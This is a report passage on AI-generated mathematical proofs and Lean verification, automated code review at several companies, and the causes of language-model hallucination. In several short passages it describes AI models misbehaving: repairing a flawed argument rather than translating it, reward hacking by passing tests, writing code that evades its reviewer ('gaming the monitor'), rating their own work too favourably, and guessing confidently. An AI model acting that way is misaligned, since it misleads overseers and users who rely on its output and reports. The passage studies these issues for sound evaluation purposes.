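A bad translation does little harm during training, since the wrong statement is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. In a contest, proving the wrong statement would not solve the problem, so people translated the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point below gold. Some solutions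 took up to three days, while the students had nine hours in total.

In DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, a large general model writes an outline in Lean that divides the theorem into smaller claims, each with `sorry` in place of its proof, and a smaller model tries to prove each claim. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, from July 2025, proves intermediate results first, keeps those that Lean accepts, and uses them and Lean's error messages to revise the main proof.

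DeepSeek reported solving 49 of the roughly 660 undergraduate competition problems in PutnamBench, and ByteDance reported solving 331. In December 2025, ByteDance reported that a successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, had solved about 88% of PutnamBench, as well as 11 of the 12 problems from that month's Putnam contest within nine hours. The developers ran these tests themselves, but where they publish the proof files, anyone can recheck them in Lean.

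In 2026 models moved on to formalising research. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how language-model agents wrote all the Lean code for a theorem behind a major result in quantum complexity theory. People organised the plan, resolved discrepancies with the original paper and audited the result.

### OpenAI's results from May to October 2026

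In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about points in a plane. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points can lie exactly one unit apart, and he expected the number to grow barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. People checked the proof. According to noze, OpenAI sent it privately to independent mathematicians, and nine researchers signed a 19-page companion paper.

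On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, with a Lean proof for each. One constructs a "non-sofic" group, which answers a central question in group theory, and another gives new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument.

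Quartz reported that the files contain no `sorry` and took this to mean that Lean had verified every step. Files without `sorry` can still rely on an extra axiom, but noze also found no added axioms and no `native_decide` in the ten main files. The repository lists its review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun. Later that month, *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) treated the argument, the manuscript and the Lean proof as separate pieces of evidence. It also stressed that an auditor can examine the evidence for a proof without reconstructing every line.

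Reports differ on the cost of the August results. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, put it at less than $2,000 for each result. OpenAI's page gives roughly $2,000 as the price of "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems." The figure therefore covers all ten results, or about $200 each on average. It doesn't include training the model or the human work on the manuscripts. Willison also notes that OpenAI didn't say how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve.

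In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether equations describing fluid flow can break down after a finite time. It is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI says it took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

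The largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published results on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

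OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on the wrong sign, so errors like this are a good reason to treat the unformalised manuscripts with more caution.

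People had checked far less of this release than of the one in May. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but the panel hasn't endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is most concerned about the proofs without Lean verification.

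On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results. It published the model's output for two, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast algorithms can be. The third is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI kept that 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders couldn't check it.

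### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a model has to translate Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A faithful version in Lean is:

```
∀ n : Nat, Even n → 2 < n →
  ∃ p q : Nat, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q
```

The symbols ∀ and ∃ mean "for every" and "there exist", and ∧ means "and". Now suppose the model writes arrows, which mean "if … then", in place of the two ∧ signs:

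```
∀ n : Nat, Even n → 2 < n →
  ∃ p q : Nat, p.Prime → q.Prime → n = p + q
```

A faulty formal translation of Goldbach's conjecture might require only two numbers p and q such that, if both are prime, they add up to n. Choosing 0 for both satisfies this requirement because zero isn't prime, and logic counts a conditional with a false condition as true. The kernel will correctly accept this proof, and the theorem can be named "Goldbach" even though its proof contains nothing about sums of primes. The same choice also proves the translated statement for 11, which isn't a sum of two primes. Testing a translation on a case that should fail can expose this kind of mistake.

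Such errors appear in the tests that researchers use to compare provers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2026 audit that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including missing assumptions and statements that are true only because nothing can meet their conditions.

The mistake in the Goldbach example is visible in the statement, but other mistakes are in definitions elsewhere. If a project defines its own term "smooth" and leaves out a requirement, every theorem about smooth functions will look right but mean something else. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) warns that a well-named term may omit a substantive requirement, and that a condition missing from the displayed theorem may be present in another file. In one project on Brownian motion, the statement and proof of the main theorem depend on 227 linked items. A tool selected 14 of them for people to check for meaning.

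That is still much less work than checking the whole proof. For the August results, a reader who trusts the kernel has to examine twelve main statements and the definitions behind them instead of 249 pages. The formal statement of one October result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long. It uses the function's definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a misleading translation. But writing four days after the release, they knew of nobody who had confirmed that the October formal statements as a whole matched the original problems.

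Careful projects make this comparison a task of its own. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) kept the theorem statements in separate files from the proofs, and reviewers compared each statement with its mathematical source. In the quantum complexity project, an author of the original paper joined the team to trace the main theorem's definitions down to Lean's basic terms and check for extra assumptions or a weakened conclusion.

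Developers can also ask a language model to do the review. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used a model to compare each Lean statement with the published paper and look for subtle errors. This helps find statements that may need correction, but a model's approval of a statement is less certain than the kernel's check of a proof.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

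Even a faithful statement doesn't guarantee that Lean has checked the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a deliberately faulty proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The faulty written proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. ChatGPT was asked to put this argument into Lean, but it found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof based on that instead. Lean accepted the new proof, but the written one was still wrong.

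When the only test of success is whether Lean accepts the result, a model is likely to repair gaps in a written argument rather than translate it as written. The model revises its code until the kernel accepts it, and if the argument has a gap, the code has to depart from the argument to pass. Under this test, a repair counts as a success just as a translation does.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean files is weaker because it needs m + 5. Both arguments sum infinitely many terms, but the Lean version makes the terms shrink faster, which requires the extra derivative. A second estimate, for the fluid's pressure, differs in both the bound and the method of proof.

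They told ChatGPT they were concerned about the translation before asking it to look for discrepancies, which invites agreement. But they also compared the paper with the code by hand, and the Lean statement they reproduce clearly contains the extra derivative. They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

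The difference matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true, provided the formal statement is right. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in new work, because Lean hasn't checked that version. The written proof also needs ordinary peer review.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. Their argument applies to a method that would resolve every ambiguity in every mathematical text. It gives reason to doubt that checking translations can be completely automated, though a specialist can still read a nine-line statement and confirm that it is the right one.

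### Whether a result is new or important

A machine-checked proof does not show that a theorem is new, because the kernel would accept a proof of one published a century ago. Only people and the published literature can establish who proved a theorem first. In the previous year's run on Erdős's problems, Google DeepMind's Aletheia found some of its answers in the existing literature. OpenAI's August results include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, about certain infinite groups. According to noze, the manuscript acknowledges a concurrent, independent counterexample by Shuoxing Zhou.

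Lean also can't establish where an idea came from, so a valid proof file is not evidence for either side in a dispute over whose ideas were used. In one such dispute, reported by Infobae, two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

Other mathematicians' use of a result is better evidence that it matters. OpenAI lists five papers that followed its unit-distance result in May. One of them, by Sawin, Thomas Bloom and two others, disproves another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Mathematicians haven't had time to follow up on many of the October results in this way. Several mathematicians found some of the questions so specific that they suspected the model had chosen them itself.

 

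According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on a favourite problem. Mathematicians may learn very little from a proof like that, even if it is correct.

### Company rules as logic

Amazon applies a similar idea to ordinary documents. Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of its Bedrock service for building applications on language models, became generally available in August 2025. They test whether a chatbot's answer agrees with a written policy, such as a company's rules on leave:

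1. A language model turns the policy document into variables and logical rules, which the customer can review and test.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and claims (what the answer concludes).
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, tests the claims against the rules.

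Suppose the policy grants parental leave to full-time staff with at least 12 months of service and refuses it to anyone with less. The rules are:

- if full_time and months ≥ 12, then eligible;
- if months < 12, then not eligible.

The solver looks for a situation that fits the rules and the premises but makes the claim false. If there is none, the claim must be true. It also looks for a situation that makes the claim true, and if there is none, the claim contradicts the policy.

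| Chatbot's answer | Result |
|---|---|
| "You work full-time and have been here 18 months, so you qualify." | Valid |
| "You have been here six months, so you qualify." | Invalid |
| "You have been here 18 months, so you qualify." | Possible, but it doesn't follow |

The third answer is right for full-time staff, but these rules don't determine the answer for part-time staff with long service. A chatbot could use this result to ask whether the employee works full-time.

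The solver's logic is reliable, but both translations come from language models. If the first model writes "months > 12" instead of "months ≥ 12", the solver will no longer confirm that a full-time employee with exactly 12 months of service qualifies. If an employee has worked part-time for two years and full-time for a week, a model has to enter a value for "months", and the policy may not specify which months count. If the answer adds that the leave is fully paid, the solver can't test that claim because these rules have no variable for pay.

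Amazon has several language models translate the same text and can flag an exchange when their translations disagree. This catches ambiguous wording, but not a misreading that the models share. The company advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is a best case, not an average. Customers would also need to know how often the system approves wrong answers and how often it fails to approve right ones on documents like their own.

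Translation is harder to check here than in mathematics. A specialist can check a theorem's translation into Lean once, because it doesn't change afterwards. Amazon's customers can review their policy rules in the same way, but each new answer needs a new translation, and usually no one is there to check it.

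## How do developers check code written by their models?

Developers mostly rely on tests and on reviewers who read the code, because few programs come with a formal proof. A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one, while a proof written in Lean can cover every natural number. As models write more of the code, companies are also using models to review it.

### A function that passes its tests

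Suppose a model has to write a Python function that returns n separate empty lists, one for each player in a card game. It writes:

```
def n_lists(n):
    row = []
    return [row] * n
```

Two tests check the number of lists and whether the first one is empty:

```
assert len(n_lists(3)) == 3
assert n_lists(3)[0] == []
```

Both pass, but the function is wrong. It creates a single list and returns three references to it, so a card added to the first player's hand appears in everyone's. A test that changed one list and then checked another would reveal the mistake, and an experienced Python programmer could spot it without running the code. The bug comes from an example in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024).

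In *Abstain and Validate* (2025), Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues at Google had a repair agent write patches for 50 bugs that automatic tools had found in the company's code. Each bug came with a test that reproduced it. The researchers compared the patches that passed this test with the known fixes and found that, on average, only about half were correct. Some of the bugs were data races, in which parts of a program use the same data at the same time in an unsafe way. The researchers suspect that some patches stopped the race by adding a lock but made other parts of the program wait too long.

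The same weakness makes reward hacking possible when training rewards a model for passing tests.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from June 2024, is a GPT-4 model that reads a question and its answer, then comments on specific passages of the answer. To train it, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries, although OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly.

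The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The contractors found it easier to agree on which critique was better when they knew where the bug was. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

Critiques that list more problems catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. To control this, OpenAI had CriticGPT generate 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of:

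reward model's score + bonus × number of comments

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs and make more false claims.

OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs, and raters preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. Those mistakes are more realistic than planted ones, but a person had already caught each of them, so the result doesn't show how well CriticGPT finds natural bugs that people overlook.

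In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Raters preferred the resulting critiques to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's alone. Adding a person mainly reduced the number of invented bugs. Unaided contractors invented the fewest, followed by contractors using CriticGPT, then CriticGPT alone, then ChatGPT. The paper shows these rates only in a chart, but McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT's rate of invented bugs and nitpicks was "still quite high".

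The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem and a person reviewed the answer with its critique, they found a serious problem in 24% of cases. When a second contractor reviewed such answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. Part of this difference arises because CriticGPT selected the answers in the first group, so the figures overstate how much a critique helps a person find problems.

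CriticGPT was less useful on difficult programming contest problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct without running them. Critiques from an early version of the model did not help them significantly.

### Why OpenAI's reviewer leaves some bugs unmentioned

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code. In December 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) described a reviewer that OpenAI had trained for whole projects as part of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, and it can read the rest of the project and run code.

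Access to the whole project matters because a change can look correct by itself and still break something elsewhere. If a function starts returning prices in cents instead of dollars, another file may still treat the result as dollars. OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the project and could run code. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

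The reviewer is designed to favour precision (the share of its warnings that are right) over recall (the share of real bugs it finds). Suppose that 10 of 100 changes contain a serious bug and two reviewers each give at most one warning per change.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy changes flagged, out of 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Sound changes flagged, out of 90 | 27 | 3 |
| Total warnings | 36 | 10 |
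| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 25% | 70% |
| Time to check the warnings, at 20 minutes each | 12 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Reviewer A catches two more bugs, but checking its warnings takes 8 hours and 40 minutes longer. The extra time is worthwhile if each missed bug creates more than 4 hours and 20 minutes of work on average and the developers read every warning. But three out of four of A's warnings are false, so the developers may stop reading them. If they checked only half of A's warnings, chosen at random, they would find 4.5 bugs on average, fewer than with B.

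OpenAI expresses the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The best balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms depends on the project, since a missed bug does much more harm in a payment system than in a personal notebook. Developers can adjust this balance by giving the reviewer written instructions. Unlike with the reviewer, OpenAI puts catching as many mistakes as possible ahead of avoiding false alarms in the automatic checks it uses in training.

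### What happens after a comment

According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. Pull request authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of the reactions people leave on the comments are positive.

These figures suggest that many developers find the comments useful, but a change to the code doesn't prove there was a bug. An author may accept a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than disputing it, or may trust a mistaken comment and make the code worse. Authors also often use Codex to make the change, so the same model may write both the comment and the fix.

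An ignored comment may still be right. Trębacz (2025), in a talk with the same title as the post, describes several occasions when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found out only after an hour's work that it was right. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

Even if a review comment is right, the change made in response may not fix the bug. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity that isn't positive. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3, and the code's author adds a check for negative numbers. The function now rejects −3 but still accepts zero. A later version fixes this too, and then another edit brings the problem back. Someone counting the comments that led to changes would record a success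 at the first edit.

OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes later need bug fixes. This would be better evidence that the reviewer prevents bugs, but the post gives no figures.

### Reviewers and repair agents at other companies

Anthropic announced Code Review in March 2026. It runs several agents that look for bugs in parallel, checks their findings to remove false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average. InfoQ (2026) reports doubts about whether this is practical for teams that make many changes.

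Google has published more about repairing code. In Cambronero and colleagues' study, its repair agent uses one model to predict from a bug report whether an attempted fix is likely to succeed, and another to judge the finished patch. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a separate agent for security flaws. CodeMender uses debuggers, program analysis and fuzzing (running a program on many generated inputs to make it fail). A language model then compares the old and new code to look for unintended changes.

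Meta has gone further by merging some changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes its RADAR system, which first excludes sensitive code and changes with a high predicted risk. A language model must then judge every part of the change safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. By May 2026 RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Meta system, ARCTIC, which points human reviewers to the parts of a change that most need attention.

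| System | What the company measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex reviewer | Comments followed by a change to the code | 52.7% |
| Anthropic's Code Review | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |
| Google's repair agent | Attempts that passed a hidden test | 11% without filtering, 53% with the strictest filter |
| Google's CodeMender | Security fixes added to open-source projects in six months | 72 |
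| Meta's RADAR | Changes later undone, and production incidents, relative to other changes | One third and one fiftieth the rate |
| Meta's ARCTIC | Problems raised by human reviewers that the system also found | 9.7% |

These results can't be used to rank the companies, even though Anthropic's figure looks far better than OpenAI's. A developer may agree with a finding but decide it isn't worth fixing, or ignore a wrong finding without marking it as wrong. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. This shows that changes are getting more attention, but it doesn't measure how many bugs remain.

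Google's result shows the same trade-off as the example of the two imaginary reviewers. One attempt at each of the 174 human-reported bugs would fix about 20 and fail on the other 154. The strictest filter leaves 12 bugs, about six with good patches and six with bad ones. Developers waste much less time but lose about 14 correct repairs.

RADAR's low incident rate is weaker evidence for automated review than it seems. Meta selected the changes RADAR reviewed partly because they were unlikely to cause incidents, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents than average under human review too. Randomly assigning eligible changes to RADAR or to people would give a fairer comparison. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate isn't causal.

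ARCTIC's low score comes from a harder test, on 208 changes in which people had found real problems. Meta's previous AI reviewer found only 3.3% of the problems. The test can underestimate precision because it counts a valid finding as wrong if no person had made it, but the low recall is a real concern. The low recall also fits what the previous reviewer tended to write about. Security accounted for 2% of its comments, compared with 19% of the human comments that had led to improvements, while style and best practices accounted for 31%, compared with 7%. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of the developers surveyed said AI review comments were incomplete at least half the time.

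### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. If the model has incorrectly learned that a library function is safe, it may use the function when writing code and approve it when reviewing.

A model may also rate its own work too highly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested 10 leading models on tasks that included judging code and approving pull requests. Models often rated an output more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own, especially if they had just written it. The effect was much weaker or absent for work by people or other models.

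Starting the review in a new conversation should reduce any bias that comes from the model seeing the code as its own earlier reply. The model might still recognise its own style, but *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that models asked to pick out their own code mostly chose the longer solution. A new conversation doesn't fill gaps in what the model knows, but running the code or reading other files can help. Google's fuzzing tools provide a more independent check, because a crash doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

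OpenAI compares the reviewer's performance on code written by Codex and by people. Authors acted on 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on those written by people. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code, and its results fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computation. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both.

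These measurements can't rule out blind spots that OpenAI's models share. The known bugs came from an earlier OpenAI reviewer's comments, which people had confirmed, so a bug that OpenAI's models consistently miss would not be in the test. It also wouldn't produce a comment for an author to act on. A better test would use bugs that people plant in Codex's code or that cause failures after release.

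The model may also learn to write code that its reviewer won't flag, which Trębacz calls gaming the monitor. Using another company's model as the reviewer would make this harder, though models trained on similar data may still make some of the same mistakes.

### When developers trust a clean review

Trębacz says that people at OpenAI have already started to rely on the reviewer and may take its thumbs-up to mean that code is safe to release. In the earlier example, Reviewer B gives no warning on 90 changes, and three of these contain a serious bug, so the risk of a serious bug in a change it passes has fallen from one in 10 to one in 30. But developers who respond by reading the code less carefully may miss bugs they would otherwise have caught.

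Developers usually leave the final decision to a person. Anthropic's automated reviewer can't approve a pull request, and *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that Google engineers review CodeMender's proposed patches before sending them to open-source projects. Google describes this as a temporary measure for the test phase. Human approval gives less protection when people have too much to read. Anthropic says that its engineers each produce 200% more code than a year earlier, and that many of its customers' pull requests are only skimmed.

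Meta has tried letting developers approve their own code changes when ARCTIC finds no serious concerns. Maddila and colleagues report no defects traced to these changes, but developers later undid 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The developers who approved their own changes had chosen to take part, and people sometimes undo a change as a precaution, so the higher rate doesn't prove that self-review let more bugs through, but it is a reason to test self-review more carefully before extending it.

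## Why do models guess, and how can they be trained to say they do not know?

Running tests can expose bad code, but users have no such test for a chatbot's claim about a stranger's date of birth, so they depend on the model to say when it doesn't know. In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

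The example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper by Kalai and two colleagues at OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining pushes a model towards making some false statements even if the training text contains none, and that tests which mark answers only as right or wrong then reward it for guessing.

### From spotting errors to making them

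The mathematical part of the paper shows that a model which can't tell valid statements from false ones will also write false ones:

1. Take all the plausible texts that a model might write, and divide them into valid texts and errors. Call the numbers of each V and E. Assume that the training text is free of errors.
2. A pretrained model gives every text a probability, so it can also serve as a classifier. It accepts a text as valid if the probability is above 1/E and rejects it otherwise.
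3. Test this classifier on a mixture. Half consists of valid texts, in the proportions found in training, and half of errors picked at random.
4. If m is the share of the mixture that the classifier gets wrong, then the rate at which the model writes errors is at least 2m − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the texts it accepts and the total frequency of those same texts in the training distribution.

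The factor of 2 follows from the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/E, while the error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. The model therefore writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. If the classifier rejects valid texts that are common in training, a calibrated model must give all the rejected texts together about as much probability as those valid texts have in training. The valid texts can account for little of this probability, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/E, so the rest must go to errors.

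Suppose a model has never seen Mia's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, which is below the cut-off, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so m is 0.5. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

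The bound is useful only when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. When there is one of each, V/E is 1 and the formula gives no information, so the paper has a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

### Facts that appear only once

Some errors, such as misspellings and unclosed brackets, disappear as models learn, because spelling and brackets follow rules. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. OpenAI compares this with labelling photographs of pets. A program can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no amount of training will let it work out an animal's birthday from the picture.

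For facts of this kind, the paper estimates a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), in which Kalai and Vempala proved a similar result for a model that had no prompts and could not decline to answer.

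The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, who used the things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Suppose a text contains 100 mentions of birthdays, and 20 of them concern people mentioned only once. If further mentions follow the same pattern, about one in five will probably concern someone the text has left out. The model cannot work out those missing birthdays. This does not mean that it forgets whatever it has read only once.

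The 20% figure also leaves out the correction terms. For birthdays, the full bound is

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and δ at zero, 20% becomes about 19%. With a million, it falls to about 8%. The rule of thumb therefore needs a very large amount of data. In the same idealised setting, the paper also gives a learning method whose error rate is no higher than roughly the share of facts seen once, so the bound can't be made much stronger.

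That setting assumes that every right answer is random and unrelated to the others, that it can be written in only one way, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. In the *Nature* version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call the last assumption unrealistic but expect even more errors when it does not hold.

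The theory also doesn't explain every hallucination in this way. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, yet few books and articles should be one-off facts, because they usually also appear in library catalogues and the reference lists of later work. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here may be a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Letter counting is a clearer case of a poor model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought and found the one D.

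### Why the bound doesn't rule out an honest model

A model that always answers "I don't know" never states anything false, and the theorem accounts for this through δ. If "I don't know" is added as a second valid reply in the example of Mia's birthday and the model always chooses it, the classifier still rejects the true date, so m is still 0.5. But the model now gives a probability of 1 to a reply that never occurs for this question in the training distribution, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero.

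The theorem therefore applies to models with a small δ, which pretraining tends to produce. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the cut-off, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, so training would normally make that change. Post-training does not push δ down in this way. OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. A program with a list of facts and a calculator, for example, could avoid hallucinating by answering the questions it covers and declining the rest.

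Adding admissions of ignorance to the pretraining text doesn't solve the problem, since the theorem already allows for plenty of them. I think they don't help because a base model learns when the text's writers said they didn't know, and the gaps in their knowledge were different from the model's.

### Exams that reward guessing

OpenAI attributes released models' guessing, even if post-training can stop it, to the tests developers use to choose and tune their models. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that guesses "10 September" when asked for an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, but no chance if it declines to answer. Under this scoring, some guess always has a higher expected score than declining, however uncertain the model is.

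The researchers checked ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but under its grading instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's hallucination it causes. Benchmarks influence a model indirectly, through developers' decisions about data and training methods. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward influences it more directly. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics, a wrong result and "I don't know" would both have earned 0 for accuracy.

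In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini ranks ahead of the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, 24% to 22%, even though it answered 75% of the questions wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini 26%. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, the scores would be −201 and −56. The newer model does much better under either rule, but it would have scored higher still, at 0, by declining every question.

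Nobody had told the models about such penalties, so their poor results under them aren't surprising. Kalai and colleagues also report that GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini when the prompt stated the scoring rule. Its lower accuracy in the original comparison therefore seems to come from declining to answer questions it could have guessed correctly. When OpenAI presented the comparison, it did not explain how it had trained GPT-5-mini to decline so often.

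### Stating the confidence target

OpenAI's proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to put the penalty in the question. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence target. For a target of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 in one place, which doesn't fit its own formula. The *Nature* version gives 3.)

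If a model is 60% confident, its expected score from answering is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. At 75%, answering and declining have the same expected score. The same calculation can lead to a different decision if the confidence target changes.

| Target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
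|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
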